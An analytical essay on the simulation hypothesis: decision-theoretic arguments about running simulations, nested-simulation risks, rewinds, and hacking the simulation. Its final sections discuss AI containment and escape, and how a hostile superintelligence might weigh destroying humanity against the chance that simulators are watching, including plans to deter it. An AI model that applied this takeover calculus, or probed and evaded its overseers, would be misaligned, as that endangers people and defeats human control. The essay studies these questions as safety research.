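| | Margaret is in base reality | Margaret is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| She runs the program | 1 | −1 |
| She refrains | 0 | 0 |

The Margaret in base reality and her simulated counterparts have the same evidence and much the same reasons, so they will tend to make the same choice. If Margaret runs the program, the Margaret in base reality probably ran it too, in which case there are a great many simulated Margarets and she is probably one of them. If she doesn't run it, the Margaret in base reality probably didn't either, and there are probably no simulated Margarets.

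Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how well things are likely to go given that one performs it. Suppose that Margaret's probability of being in base reality, given that she runs the program, is 0.01, as it would be if 99 simulated Margarets made the same choice for every one in base reality. The expected utility of running it is then

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.98

Refraining has an expected utility of 0, so she should refrain. The same holds whenever the probability is below one half.

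Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would bring about. Running the program can't turn Margaret into a simulation, so this theory uses her present probability that running it would kill her, without assuming that she will run it. Call that probability q. The expected utility of running the program is

(1 − q) × 1 + q × (−1) = 1 − 2q

This is positive if q is below one half and negative if q is above it. But q depends on what Margaret expects to do. Suppose she would put q at 0.99 if she were sure she would run the program, and at 0.01 if she were sure she would not. When she is sure she will not run it, running it has an expected utility of +0.98, so she has reason to run it. As she becomes more confident that she will run it, q rises, and once she is sure, the expected utility is −0.98, so she has reason not to. The two options have equal expected utility only when she is exactly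 50% confident that she will run the program.

According to Greene, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce would conclude that causal decision theory recommends neither option here. Others take such cases as evidence against the theory. In a similar example by Andy Egan, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths, but you are fairly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Before deciding, you think you are probably not a psychopath, so causal decision theory recommends pressing the button, which many philosophers find absurd. Greene likewise finds running Margaret's program intuitively irrational.

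The instability depends partly on Greene's payoffs, which he deliberately chose to favor running the program. Suppose that dying is 1,000 times as bad as the results are good. Running the program then has a positive causal expected utility only if q is below about one in 1,000. Even for a Margaret who is sure she will refrain, with q at 0.01, running it has an expected utility of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000), or about −9. Refraining is the better choice under both theories, so she has no reason to change her mind. This result requires only a small chance that she is simulated even if she refrains, for instance because somebody other than a Margaret is running the simulation.

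Greene also concludes that if Margaret expects not to use the program, for reasons that would be equally good in base reality, she can infer before finishing it that she is not simulated, and that she has little reason to write a program she will not use.

### How far our position resembles hers

Greene thinks Margaret's reasoning is a good starting point for us too. If it applied fully, we should not create ancestor simulations, and we should believe that we live in base reality. He considers several ways our position differs from hers.

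Margaret knows that running the program would kill a simulated version of her, while we don't know that starting simulations would end a simulated world. Greene answers that we also have far more to lose relative to what we would gain, so even an uncertain risk matters. In the earlier discussion of simulation tests, our credence in the simulation hypothesis dropped out of the calculation, because a test that only looks for evidence of a simulation is worthless in base reality. Running simulations could be useful in base reality, so here the credence matters. Let s be our credence that we are simulated, t the chance that starting simulations would then end our world, V the value of the simulations and L the loss if the world ends. The expected value of starting is

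(1 − st)V − stL

If L is a million times V, starting simulations is worthwhile only if st is below about one in a million. If s is 0.2, t would have to be below five in a million, but if s is 0.001, t would only have to be below one in 1,000. Someone who thinks the simulation hypothesis very unlikely therefore has a better reason for starting simulations than for running a pointless test.

Simulators might also permit a few nested levels. Greene doubts that this reduces the risk much, because we don't know how many levels they permit, and they might prefer to use their computing power for simulations without nesting. It reduces the risk even less if the permitted levels fill up. If each world runs 1,000 simulations until the limit is reached, about 99.9% of all worlds are on the last level, where starting another simulation would exceed the limit.

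A more serious difference is that Margaret's simulator is another Margaret, while our simulators may reason quite differently from us or care less about their own survival. They might not even be human, and Turchin and colleagues think Greene's puzzle is much weaker if aliens are simulating us. Even if any sufficiently rational simulators would reason as we do, some civilizations in an infinite universe would take the risk anyway.

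Greene gives two answers. First, dangerous technologies such as self-replicating nanobots raise the same worry about reckless users, and if advanced civilizations can't control those users, most such civilizations probably destroy themselves before they simulate anyone. Second, reckless simulators give us no additional reason to start simulations. If they exist, our refusal to run simulations is weaker evidence that we live in base reality, so some risk remains even for people who are sure they will refrain. That remaining risk makes refraining the stable choice, as in the higher-stakes version of Margaret's case.

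The second answer is right about the decision, but it means Greene has to give up part of his conclusion. If our simulators choose independently of us, we might refrain from simulating anyone and still be in a simulation, so we can't infer from our own caution that we live in base reality.

Turchin and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that humanity permit simulations of past minds only if the people in them continue to live elsewhere after the simulation ends. Under evidential reasoning, adopting this policy would be some evidence that our own simulators had adopted it too. The continued lives would also need computing power, but Turchin and colleagues think they would need less than unlimited nesting of simulations, because the simulators could run them slowly.

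### Whether starting a simulation is evidence of being in one

Greene's argument relies on a claim Bostrom made in 2006. Bostrom wrote that if we were ever about to switch on ancestor simulations, this would be very strong evidence against the first two of his three alternatives, leaving only the simulation hypothesis. Neukart and colleagues reason similarly that if people inside one of our simulations simulated their own universe, this would strongly indicate that we are already in a chain of simulations.

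Thomas argues that the inference can fail. Suppose people in base reality create 100 simulated worlds, people in each of those create 100 more, and the process stops there. About 99% of the simulated worlds (10,000 of 10,100) then contain no simulations, while base reality does. Following the philosopher Peter J. Lewis, Thomas concludes that finding simulations in our world could be powerful evidence that we are *not* simulated.

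The strength of the evidence is the probability of finding simulations if we are simulated, divided by the probability of finding them if we are not. In this example, the first probability is 100/10,100 and the second is 1, so the evidence favours base reality by a factor of 101. The discovery lowers the odds that we are simulated from 10,100:1 to 100:1, which still leaves us about 99% confident that we are simulated.

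Bostrom had a different effect in mind. Until someone builds a simulation, we don't know whether civilizations ever do, and our own success would help settle the question. Suppose we give equal credence to a picture in which nobody ever runs simulations and to Thomas's picture with 10,101 worlds. Our credence in being simulated is then about 50%. If we start running simulations, we can discard the first picture, and the credence rises to 99%, as Bostrom would expect. Now replace Thomas's picture with one in which people in base reality run 100 simulations and stop each of them before its inhabitants can start their own. Our credence again begins at about 50%, but it falls to zero if we start running simulations, because only people in base reality ever do so.

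So the evidence can point either way, depending on how many simulated civilizations reach the same decision. In Margaret's case, that number is large because her simulations are variations on the life of someone who wrote the program. Even if only one simulated Margaret in 1,000 finishes it, a million simulations would contain 1,000 Margarets facing the decision, compared with one in base reality. Simulations of our history might end before anyone faces that decision. One made to study the First World War might stop in the 1920s, and simulators worried about nesting might stop every run before the danger arose. Thomas's argument therefore doesn't challenge Greene's conclusion about Margaret, but it weakens the inference from her case to ours.

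Thomas adds that we might know only that our computers *appear* to be running simulated worlds. He sees no reason to think this appearance would be much more likely if we were simulated. If simulators fake the results of nested simulations, a simulated civilization might see exactly what an unsimulated one would see, so it couldn't use its apparent success to work out whether it was simulated.

How the danger appears to the inhabitants also depends on when the simulators step in. If they stop simulations shortly before the inhabitants can start their own, the risk comes while the technology is still under development, and a civilization that gets as far as starting one is not in danger from that rule. If they stop simulations at the moment the inhabitants start their own, nearly every civilization that reaches that point may be simulated, but one that still exists a week later has good evidence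 that this rule does not apply to it.

### Risks from the levels above

Our simulators' world may also be a simulation, and if it ends, ours does too, even if our simulators tolerate everything we do. Torres (2014), in *Why Running Simulations May Mean the End is Near*, calls this "death by transitivity". It could happen without anyone deciding to shut down a simulation. For example, a civilization five levels above ours might start a war in which a bomb destroys the computer, and every world that depends on that computer would disappear.

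Torres argues that such risks accumulate with depth. Motherboard's *Why You Don't Want to Live in a Simulation* illustrates this with a stack of ten levels in which ten things could go wrong on each, which gives 90 ways for the bottom level to end because of something above it. With 1,000 levels there would be 9,990 ways. These counts say little about the danger unless we know how likely each event is. If each of the n levels above ours has an independent probability r of failing in a given period, our probability of surviving that period is

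(1 − r)ⁿ

If r is 1% a century, a world with one level above it has a 99% chance of lasting the century. The chance falls to about 90% with ten levels above it, 37% with 100 levels, and about one in 23,000 with 1,000 levels.

The formula could easily exaggerate the risk, because the levels may not be independent. Civilizations that simulate their own past might use similar software and make similar mistakes. If one shared defect had a 1% chance of ending all 100 levels and otherwise ended none, the chance of survival would be 99% instead of 37%. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* notes that a fault on one level can cause faults on the levels that depend on it, and that a shortage of computing power in base reality affects everything below. To avoid counting the same disaster many times, r should include only failures that begin on the level in question.

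The levels may also run at different speeds. Turchin and colleagues expect time inside a simulation to pass faster than it does for the simulators. If each level runs 1,000 times faster than the one above, a century for us lasts about five weeks for our simulators, less than an hour for theirs and three seconds on the level above that. Even if each of those civilizations has a 1% chance of failing in a century of its own time, together they add only about a 1 in 100,000 risk to our century. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider simulations that run slowly, so that whole civilizations above could rise and fall during one simulated lifetime. If each level ran ten times slower than the one above, with the same 1% risk, three levels above us would reduce our chance of surviving the century to about 1 in 70,000. They think most civilizations would avoid this, since a very slow simulation is much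 less useful.

The danger also depends on how many levels of simulation are above us. Torres thinks we are probably near the bottom, because each simulation can start several others, so the lower levels should contain the most worlds. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard's calculation gives the opposite answer when people are counted instead of worlds. If each level has half as many people as the one above, only about one simulated person in 500 lives ten or more levels below base reality. And if Bostrom is right that most simulated civilizations never run simulations, there may be hardly any deep levels.

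Our survival so far is also some evidence against a deep stack of simulations, provided that our recorded history really happened inside the simulation. If each level above a world had a 1% chance per century of causing its shutdown, about 60% of worlds with one level above them would last 5,000 years. With 100 levels above them, and time running at the same speed on every level, fewer than one in 10²¹ would last that long.

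## Software faults, repairs and rewinds

A fault in our simulation could also end our world without anyone deciding to. *Business models for the simulation hypothesis* (2024) points out that all software has bugs, so a bug could bring down a simulated universe, as could a hardware failure or an outside hacker who wanted the computer for something else. We can't influence the hardware or the hackers, but one of our experiments might trigger a bug by creating conditions that the program's developers never tested.

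### Reaching untested conditions

In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Engineers had reused guidance software from the smaller Ariane 4, and it failed when it had to store a number related to the rocket's sideways speed in a space that could hold nothing above 32,767. The Ariane 4 never produced a number that large, so the fault had done no harm. A simulated world could have a similar fault in its rules for extreme energies or temperatures, and run normally until someone built a machine that reached them.

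In *Living in a Simulated Universe*, the cosmologist Barrow describes a slower failure that needs no experiment. The simulators' knowledge of physics would probably have gaps and errors, whose effects would build up until the world "would cease to compute". To prevent this, the simulators could patch each problem as it arose or use error-correcting codes. The inhabitants might then notice sudden glitches or slow drifts in the constants of nature. In 2001, Barrow and several astronomers reported signs that the number that sets the strength of electromagnetism had changed very slightly over billions of years. Later measurements have not confirmed the change, and a real drift could have an ordinary physical cause.

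Braddon-Mitchell and Latham consider whether a successful simulation test could crash the program or change its laws. They reply that only terrible programming would allow this, and that a badly written program could fail in all sorts of circumstances, so there is no particular reason to expect a simulation test to be the trigger. If anything, the programmers may have taken more care over such an interesting event.

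This is a good reply about tests that only observe, such as a search for patterns in cosmic rays, but it is less reassuring about extreme physics experiments. Programs fail more often in untested conditions, so an experiment that reaches such conditions carries more risk than an ordinary event, whether or not anyone intends it as a simulation test.

Cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions than particle colliders, which are the usual example. When a cosmic-ray proton with an energy E of 10¹¹ GeV hits a proton at rest in the atmosphere, the energy available in the collision is about √(2mE), where m is the proton's mass of 0.94 GeV. This is roughly 430,000 GeV, about 30 times the 13,600 GeV of the Large Hadron Collider. However, a program that uses on-demand rendering might have skipped the details of collisions that nobody recorded. Extreme cold is a better example because physicists have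 cooled gases to less than a billionth of a degree above absolute zero, while the coldest known natural place, the Boomerang Nebula, is at about one degree.

These conditions may still be familiar to the simulators. If our world is an ancestor simulation, people in base reality probably built similar machines, and earlier runs may have included them too. Turchin and colleagues expect attentive simulators to have removed most bugs in early runs, so faults would accumulate only in unattended simulations. Suppose 1,000 earlier runs included a particular experiment. The chance that a fault that crashes one run in 100 never appeared would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A fault that crashes one run in 100,000 would probably have escaped notice, but it would also be very unlikely to crash ours. The risk is larger if ours is one of the first runs, or if we try something that nobody in base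 reality ever did.

A crash might not end our world permanently. Researchers who run long simulations today usually save the program's state at intervals so they can resume after a failure. Simulators who did the same could restart our world from the last save. They might instead redesign it and restart it under different rules, which would not help us.

### Whether a repaired world is still useful

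In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom imagines a "director" who responds to an error by editing the brains of the people who noticed it. The director could also go back a few seconds and replay events so that the error never occurs. Simulators could respond to a discovery in the same ways. Both methods require them to know what people have noticed, and Bostrom thinks posthuman simulators would have enough computing power to follow the beliefs in all human brains at all times.

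Editing brains is easiest when only one person has glimpsed an anomaly. A pattern in cosmic rays would spread from data files to researchers, journals and newspapers, and the simulators would have to change all of these consistently, along with the effects of every decision people had based on the discovery. Rewinding a few seconds would not help, because the telescopes would have collected the data over years. The simulators would have to return to a much earlier save and correct the flaw, or the telescopes would record the same pattern again.

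Simulators with a planet-sized computer could easily keep old saves. If recording the state of one brain takes about 10¹⁵ bits, recording 8 billion brains takes about 10²⁵. Daily saves for 5,000 years would take roughly 10³¹ bits, less than a quadrillionth of the estimated memory of a Jupiter-sized computer. Saving the surroundings would take more memory, but simulators who rendered them on demand would have only part of them to store.

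The main reason to doubt that researchers would repair a simulation is the relevance problem, Greene's point that a modified run may no longer answer its original question. He thinks changes to physical laws or human psychology would do the most damage to studies of human beliefs and behaviour, though he admits that it is hard to know how large a change must be to matter.

The relevance problem seems much weaker for a rewind that undoes a discovery. On Greene's account, the discovery spoils the data because it takes history somewhere that an unsimulated history would not have gone. If the simulators return to a save from before the discovery and correct the flaw, the discovery never happens and nobody's mind has been tampered with. The only change is the removal of a flaw that base reality never had, so a historian could use that run.

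The simulators would need to treat false alarms differently. People in base reality sometimes mistake an instrument error for a great discovery, so simulators who erased every such episode would make their histories too calm.

Greene expects termination partly because programmers today tend to restart faulty programs from the beginning. But restarting from a save is also common, and it wastes less work. If a run has covered 10,000 years of history, going back ten years means repeating 0.1% of that history instead of all of it. Researchers who keep saves and can find the flaw therefore have a good reason to rewind the simulation rather than terminate it, which lowers the chance that a discovery would end the world.

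Limiting our computing power would be harder to combine with the simulators' research. Bostrom suggests that simulators might stop a civilization from using too much computing power, but the limit would have to stay in place for as long as people wanted more. If our chips stopped improving in 2030 for a reason that did not exist in base reality, our economy and science would drift further from any unsimulated history every year. Simulators who only wanted to study an earlier period might not mind, but they would then have little reason to keep the simulation running.

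### Whether a rewind destroys anyone

If the simulators corrected a flaw without rewinding the simulation, most people would lose nothing. Physicists would stop seeing an odd result and would probably blame their equipment. A limit on computing could do much more harm, because people could lose any medicines or scientific results that depended on larger computers. They might never learn that anyone had imposed the limit, because it could look like an ordinary law of physics.

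How much harm a rewind does depends on what it takes for a person to survive. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes the physical criterion, the view that a person continues to exist only if enough of the same brain does. Someone who accepts this view might regard the restored people as mere replicas and conclude that a rewind kills everybody. But the view is hard to apply to simulated people, because computers constantly move and overwrite data. If a simulated person could not survive copying, they might not survive an ordinary second either.

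Parfit himself thought that what matters is psychological continuity, which consists of links such as memory, intention and character, whatever causes them. Suppose that the simulators save our world on Monday and return to that save on Friday. Everyone alive on Monday carries on from there, and each life loses four days. Parfit described a similar experience of his own. He had taken sleeping pills that left him awake for an hour but erased his memory of the second half. The man who woke up was continuous with the Parfit of the first half-hour but not with the Parfit of the second. Speaks (2018) points out in *Personal identity and division* that the idea of taking such a pill doesn't terrify us.

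A longer rewind would be worse. If the simulators went back 30 years, a fifty-year-old would be twenty again, without the memories, friendships or projects of those years. On Parfit's view, psychological connections come in degrees, and the twenty-year-old would have very few to the fifty-year-old. A commenter under *Don't Fear The Simulators* made the same point and added that a reload from before you were born would not help you much.

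About 130 million babies are born each year, so a rewind of ten years would remove more than a billion children. Some who were already in the womb at the time of the save might be born again. But small differences in timing determine which sperm fertilizes which egg, so once the new run diverged from the old one, most of the later children would be different people. The original children would be gone on either view of survival, and for them the rewind would be no better than termination. A rewind would also bring back people who had died since the save, about 60 million for each year rewound.

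Editing memories would spare the children, though nobody would have agreed to it. In the simplest case it would resemble Parfit's pill. It would be worse if the simulators replaced the lost memories with false ones, or changed people's beliefs and ambitions to keep them from making the discovery again.

### Why an erased discovery would leave no trace

Parfit could prepare for his amnesia by writing himself a letter, and he once found one under his razor. A rewind would erase the letter too. It would return everything people could check, including their memories, notebooks and instruments, to its saved state. That state is the same however many times the world has reached it, so nothing in it could reveal an earlier discovery. The lack of a confirmed discovery in our records therefore doesn't show that nobody has ever made one.

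Editing memories might leave traces, because the simulators could overlook a photograph or backup file that contradicted the new ones. But encrypting such evidence would not protect it. Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard imagine a simulated scientist, Alice, who uses an encrypted quantum computation to hide information from her simulators. Because the simulators control the hardware, they could pause her world, take the relevant part of the computation and run it through a circuit that leaves out her encryption.

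Bostrom is very sceptical of people who say they have seen glitches. Some people would report glitches even in an unsimulated world, because people hallucinate, misremember and commit fraud. He thinks these remain the most plausible explanations for such reports even if we are simulated.

### Trying to exploit the simulation or contact the simulators

Some people want to look for faults deliberately. Yampolskiy (2022), in *Hacking the Simulation*, asks whether intelligent agents in a virtual world could escape it. He starts from research on AI containment, which studies how to keep an AI from affecting anything outside a controlled environment. He reads this research as showing that nobody can contain an advanced AI forever, and concludes that people should be able to escape from a simulation, at least with the help of a superintelligence. Conversely, if escape is impossible, containing an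 AI should be possible.

A commenter on a post about *How to Escape From the Simulation*, the version of the paper published in Seeds of Science, objected that the environments people build for AI leak by design, because their builders want useful work from the AI and so have to let information in and out. Our world shows no sign of such an exchange. The comparison is also weakened by a difference in ability. People worry about containing a superintelligence because it would be much more capable than its captors, whereas we are probably much less capable than our simulators. A superintelligence built inside the simulation might narrow the gap, but the simulators could have better ones.

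Rewinds let the simulators undo a successful escape, as long as they notice it before it has caused something outside the simulation that they can't reverse. This largely removes an advantage that people hoping to escape might claim, which is that the inhabitants need to succeed only once while the simulators have to stop every attempt.

Bibeau-Delisle and Brassard consider people who try to escape by moving their minds into simulated worlds of their own. The simulators could intercept the data and send the escapees somewhere else. The authors joke that simulators who were angry enough might choose a simulated hell, which would be worse than termination.

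Trying to contact the simulators need not involve a fault in the program. People in base reality could also send messages to simulators they imagined, so a message alone would not make our history differ from an unsimulated one. A reply would, but the simulators would decide whether to send one.

Exploiting a fault is more dangerous. Hackers often attack software with inputs that its programmers did not foresee, and failed attacks often crash it. Braddon-Mitchell and Latham's reply doesn't cover attempts to hack the simulation, because hackers would look for the conditions in which programs are most likely to fail. Bostrom advises against any such attempt, though he thinks it would have no chance of working. The possible rewards are larger than those of a simulation test, and another commenter under *Don't Fear The Simulators* hoped for shortcuts such as faster-than-light travel. But without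 access to the program, nobody could tell in advance whether an exploit would allow such travel or stop the world.

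## How a superintelligence might weigh the risk

Humans can't yet build a planet-sized computer, run ancestor simulations or systematically search physics for faults. A superintelligence might be able to do all three within a short time, so it would face choices that people have only discussed in theory. It would also have a special reason to suspect that its world was simulated, because the arrival of the first superintelligence may be the event that simulators most want to study.

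### Simulations of the first superintelligence

Turchin and colleagues use the term "singularity simulation" for a simulation that tests how the creation of a self-improving AI might turn out. They expect a mature AI to run many of these. It could learn how AIs like itself come about, check new versions of itself for safety, and estimate what kinds of AI exist elsewhere in the universe. That estimate would help with acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. They guess that studying how to confine an early AI would take between ten and a few thousand simulations, and that making every possible hostile AI doubt whether its world is real might take trillions.

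*Our Reality* (Miller and Turchin, 2025) proposes a less friendly simulator, a "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of a superintelligence that uses everything it can reach for a goal people don't share. As it spreads through space it may meet rivals, so it has reason to work out in advance what they are likely to value, how much of its resources to put into weapons and whom it could trade with. Because evolved minds vary much less than the AIs they could build, Miller and Turchin expect the maximizer to simulate many evolved species and record what kind of superintelligence each one creates.

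They argue that this would explain why we live so close to the invention of superintelligence, why we see no aliens, and why nobody steps in to prevent suffering. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite both the world's complexity and the simplicity of its laws as support, but admit that the second point weakens the first. A commenter raised a bigger problem by pointing out that engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule. A maximizer that only wanted to know which AIs appear could probably use much cruder models, possibly with nobody conscious in them. In that case, conscious people would have little reason to think they were in such a simulation.

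If singularity simulations exist, they probably don't run for long after the superintelligence appears. According to Turchin and colleagues, simulators who stop before the AI starts improving itself miss the most interesting data, but if they continue, the AI's demand for computing grows enormously, partly because it may run singularity simulations of its own. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or restart once humans either lose control to a superintelligence or make sure they never build one. They add that running an actual superintelligence could be dangerous for the simulators, who might prefer to stop early and infer the rest.

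A new superintelligence has more reason than we do to think it is simulated, since so many simulations may be about AIs in its position. That is a reason for caution. But if those simulations are about to end whatever it does, it would gain very little by being cautious, since an experiment that brings the end forward from Friday to Thursday takes away only one day.

### Comparing the gain with the loss

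Suppose the superintelligence is considering a project that would be useful in base reality but might lead simulators to end a simulated world. Let G be the gain from the project in base reality. As before, s is the credence in being simulated, t the added chance of termination in that case, and L the loss, here measured by the superintelligence's own goals. If the project would be worth nothing inside a simulation, the superintelligence should go ahead if

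(1 − s)G > s t L

Dividing both sides by sL gives the largest added risk that it should accept:

t < ((1 − s) / s) × (G / L)

The credence s affects the answer, as it does for the decision to start simulations. A superintelligence whose s rises from 0.5 to 0.99 should accept only about a hundredth as much added risk.

The goals matter even more, because they determine G and L. The table applies the rule to three kinds of superintelligence, one of which considers two projects. The values are illustrative, and G and L use the same unit within each row.

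| What the superintelligence values | Project | G | L | Highest acceptable t if s = 0.5 | Highest acceptable t if s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only outcomes in base reality | Any useful project | 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit |
| Its computation, wherever it runs | One risky experiment | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
| Its computation, wherever it runs | A planet-sized computer | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10³² | No limit | No limit |
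| A modest goal it can easily meet | One risky experiment | 0.001 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A superintelligence might want as many paperclips as possible in base reality and not count simulated ones. If it is in a simulation, it can't make any real paperclips, so it loses nothing if the simulation ends. It should go ahead with the experiment even if it is 99.9% sure that it is simulated, because only the 0.1% chance that it isn't matters to its goal.

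There are two exceptions. The simulators could reward the AI with resources in base reality, which it could lose if the simulation were terminated. They might also use the simulation to decide how to treat real AIs. If the maximizer running Miller and Turchin's simulation sees a simulated paperclip-making AI behave aggressively, it may devote more resources to weapons against the real paperclip makers it meets. A simulated AI that thought the simulator was gathering data for this purpose could therefore have a reason to behave well for the sake of real paperclips.

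The second kind of superintelligence wants to perform a calculation, such as finding more and more digits of a number. A physical computer does the work whether or not the superintelligence is simulated, so the digits count in both cases and termination is a real loss. Suppose an experiment would speed up its work by one part in a million. It would be risking all its future work for a gain one-millionth as large, so at s = 0.5 it should refuse unless t is below one in a million. If the experiment would help equally in a simulation that survived, we add s(1 − t)G to the left side of the rule. The limit on t then rises to about two in a million at s = 0.5 and about one in a million at s = 0.99, so it depends much less on the credence s.

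The same superintelligence should be far bolder about building a planet-sized computer, which would perform about 3 × 10⁵¹ operations over a century. If simulators would never let it use more computing than the world's AI chips provided in 2026, or about 10³² operations in a century, it would have little to lose by building the computer. It should then build it even if the simulators were certain to end the world in response, unless it thought the chance of being in base reality was below about one in 3 × 10¹⁹. This assumes that it values every additional operation equally and that simulators would keep this limit for as long as its world lasted. If they would eventually let it grow, L could be as large as G, and it should be much more careful.

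The third kind has a goal it can almost certainly achieve with its existing resources, such as keeping one machine running for 1,000 years. An experiment might raise its chance of success in base reality from 99.8% to 99.9%, while termination would reduce that chance to zero. It therefore has good reason to avoid even a small risk of termination, and little use for an enormous computer. It could still be dangerous if it tried to make success ever more certain. To protect one machine, it might build defences across the galaxy if it thought each one helped slightly.

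A superintelligence that takes the simulation hypothesis seriously won't necessarily be careful. The most cautious agents are those that could lose something if they are in a simulation and have little more to gain if they are in base reality.

### Waiting and using safer methods

A superintelligence may also be able to postpone the project. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach, because the universe is expanding. That is about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies a civilization starting from Earth could reach. If alien civilizations are also taking territory, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million a year.

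A delay of 1,000 years would then mean losing between one part in 5 million and one part in 100,000 of the reachable universe. For a superintelligence that could lose roughly the whole reachable universe through termination, the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the overall chance of termination by more than that fraction. Delay is riskier for an AI with competitors on Earth, since a rival could use the time to overtake it.

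A superintelligence could gather evidence about whether it is in a singularity simulation by waiting, without doing anything risky. Suppose it starts out 90% confident that it is in one, and that after a superintelligence appears in such simulations, 90% of those still running end each year. If its world survives the first year, its confidence falls to about 47%, because only a tenth of those simulations would have lasted that long. It falls to about 8% after two years and about 1% after three.

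But this works only for simulators who stop on a schedule. If they intervene only when somebody uses too much computing, an idle superintelligence will survive whether or not it is simulated, so it learns nothing by waiting. Simulators who started the run to see what a superintelligence does might also end it if the superintelligence does nothing. A commenter under *Our Reality* suggested, by contrast, that humans could prolong the simulation by pausing AI development for a limited time, because the simulator would have to wait for its answer. That assumes the simulator would rather wait than start another run. Miller and Turchin's maximizer might not wait, because it has many other runs to learn from.

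A safer method may provide most of the benefit. The superintelligence could analyse old data, observe an extreme event in nature instead of creating one, or use a statistical model of a society instead of simulating its people. Suppose the safer method achieves 90% of the gain with 1% of the added risk. The comparison is then between the extra gain and the extra risk:

(1 − s) × 0.1G > s × 0.99t × L

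For the experiment in the table's second row, with s at 0.5, the highest acceptable t falls from one in a million to about one in 10 million. Many projects that look worthwhile when the alternative is doing nothing would fail this comparison. An AI that values computation itself has a harder time replacing a planet-sized computer, because a method that uses less computing gives it less of what it values.

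A superintelligence could also increase its computing gradually. Surviving each step would show that any simulators could supply at least that much, but it might get no warning before a step that required too much. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a shutdown lasting milliseconds for the simulators could take years inside the simulation, and that the stars might disappear first. Even if that happened, the superintelligence would probably have no way to tell the simulators that it was willing to stop.

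### Using the doubt to restrain an AI

In 2007, Rolf Nelson proposed on a mailing list that people use this doubt to protect themselves from a hostile AI. He imagined a rogue AI about to turn the Earth into a computer to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places. Long before anyone built such an AI, people would publicly promise that if they got a friendly AI instead, they would have it simulate the rogue one. The simulated AI would have the same evidence as the real one. People would switch it off before it finished its calculation if it tried to destroy humanity, but let it finish if it spared them. A real rogue AI that had read the promise could not be sure whether it was real or simulated.

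Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of completing the calculation if it destroys humanity in base reality, a 95% chance if it spares humanity, and no chance if it attacks people in one of these simulations. If s is its credence that it is in such a simulation, attacking gives it a 0.99(1 − s) chance of completing the calculation, so it should spare humanity whenever s is above about 4%. The threshold is this low because the AI has a modest goal and gains very little by attacking.

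Nelson thought his plan would probably fail but was worth trying given the stakes. *Things that could go wrong* (Nelson, 2007) lists six ways it could fail. The AI might destroy the world before it considers the simulation hypothesis, or reason in a way that wrongly rejects it. Its programmers might build in the assumption that its world is real, or it might evolve a habit of acting on that assumption. Its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation (the first case in the table above). It might also create many simulated copies of itself.

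That last possibility is a serious problem for anyone who wants to deter an AI. A hostile AI that expects to win could plan to simulate its own early life many times and reward the copies that attacked. If it reasons as Margaret might about her program, it will take its willingness to do this as evidence that it is already in one of those simulations, where attacking is rewarded. Matolcsi discusses a similar strategy and says that he doesn't know how to reason about it.

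In the comments, Nelson added a possibility that the writer Gwern had suggested by email. The AI might use more and more computing power to find out whether its universe has a limit. To maintain the deception, the simulators would have to supply that power, fake the results or discourage the attempt. If the AI knew that they could do none of these, it might stop worrying about them.

Bostrom discussed the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". He pointed out that a young superintelligence, which has not yet spread beyond one planet, would take far less computing to simulate than a mature one that controls galaxies. Mature civilizations could therefore simulate huge numbers of young superintelligences, and a young superintelligence should assign a substantial probability to being one of them. It might then restrict itself to behaviour it thinks the simulators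 would approve of, even if no simulators exist.

### Ten planets for sparing one

Matolcsi replaces the threat in Nelson's proposal with an offer. A civilization that builds an AI with good goals would later run many simulations of societies at our stage and let a hostile AI take over in each one. If the AI leaves the humans alive and free, and changes its code so that it will never harm them, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in base reality. If it harms people, the simulators stop it, though for ethical reasons they may let it keep running on a server.

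The offer gives even a maximizer that cares only about base reality a reason for restraint. By sparing the Earth, it loses one planet if it is not simulated and gains ten if it is in one of these simulations. If s is the probability that it is in one of these simulations, it should accept when 10s > 1 − s, or when s is above 1/11 (about 9%).

The AI also loses the reward if it starts testing whether it is simulated before it has changed its code. Matolcsi counts building much smarter successors as a test, as well as starting large-scale space colonization, because the simulators would have to simulate a much bigger world. The rule makes sense for the simulators, who need the AI to commit itself while it is still unsure. An AI that believed in such simulators would risk ten planets by testing early, for information it could collect later without penalty.

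One test Matolcsi considers involves no physics. He thinks benevolent simulators would not create a being that could never become glad to exist. An AI could therefore try to create a permanently miserable mind and see whether anybody stopped it. He says the simulators would step in before the mind existed, and that the attempt would break the rules. If nobody stepped in, the AI would have good evidence against benevolent simulators, but none against indifferent ones.

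The payments have to be large enough to cover all the civilizations that fail. Let F be the number of civilizations that lose control to a hostile AI for each one that succeeds. Each successful civilization simulates n such AIs and pays R planets to each one that cooperates. An AI that can't tell whether it is simulated should put the odds that it is at n to F. It gains R planets in the first case and loses one in the second, so cooperation is worthwhile if

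nR > F

The left side is also the total that a successful civilization gives away. If half of all civilizations succeed, F is 1, and giving ten planets to one simulated AI is more than enough. If one in a million succeeds, that civilization has to give away about a million planets, which it could spare if it had many galaxies.

Nate Soares, who had argued against such hopes before Matolcsi wrote, thinks that F could be astronomically large. In comments that Matolcsi quotes, he supposes that success might depend on 75 separate quantum events, each with even odds of turning out in our favor. F would then be 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²². He estimates that the reachable universe has roughly that many star systems, so the successful civilization would have to give up about one planet for every star. Matolcsi doubts that our chances are so poor. He also argues that the planets could come from any civilization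 similar enough to ours to think of the same plan, including one whose history separated from ours 200 years ago.

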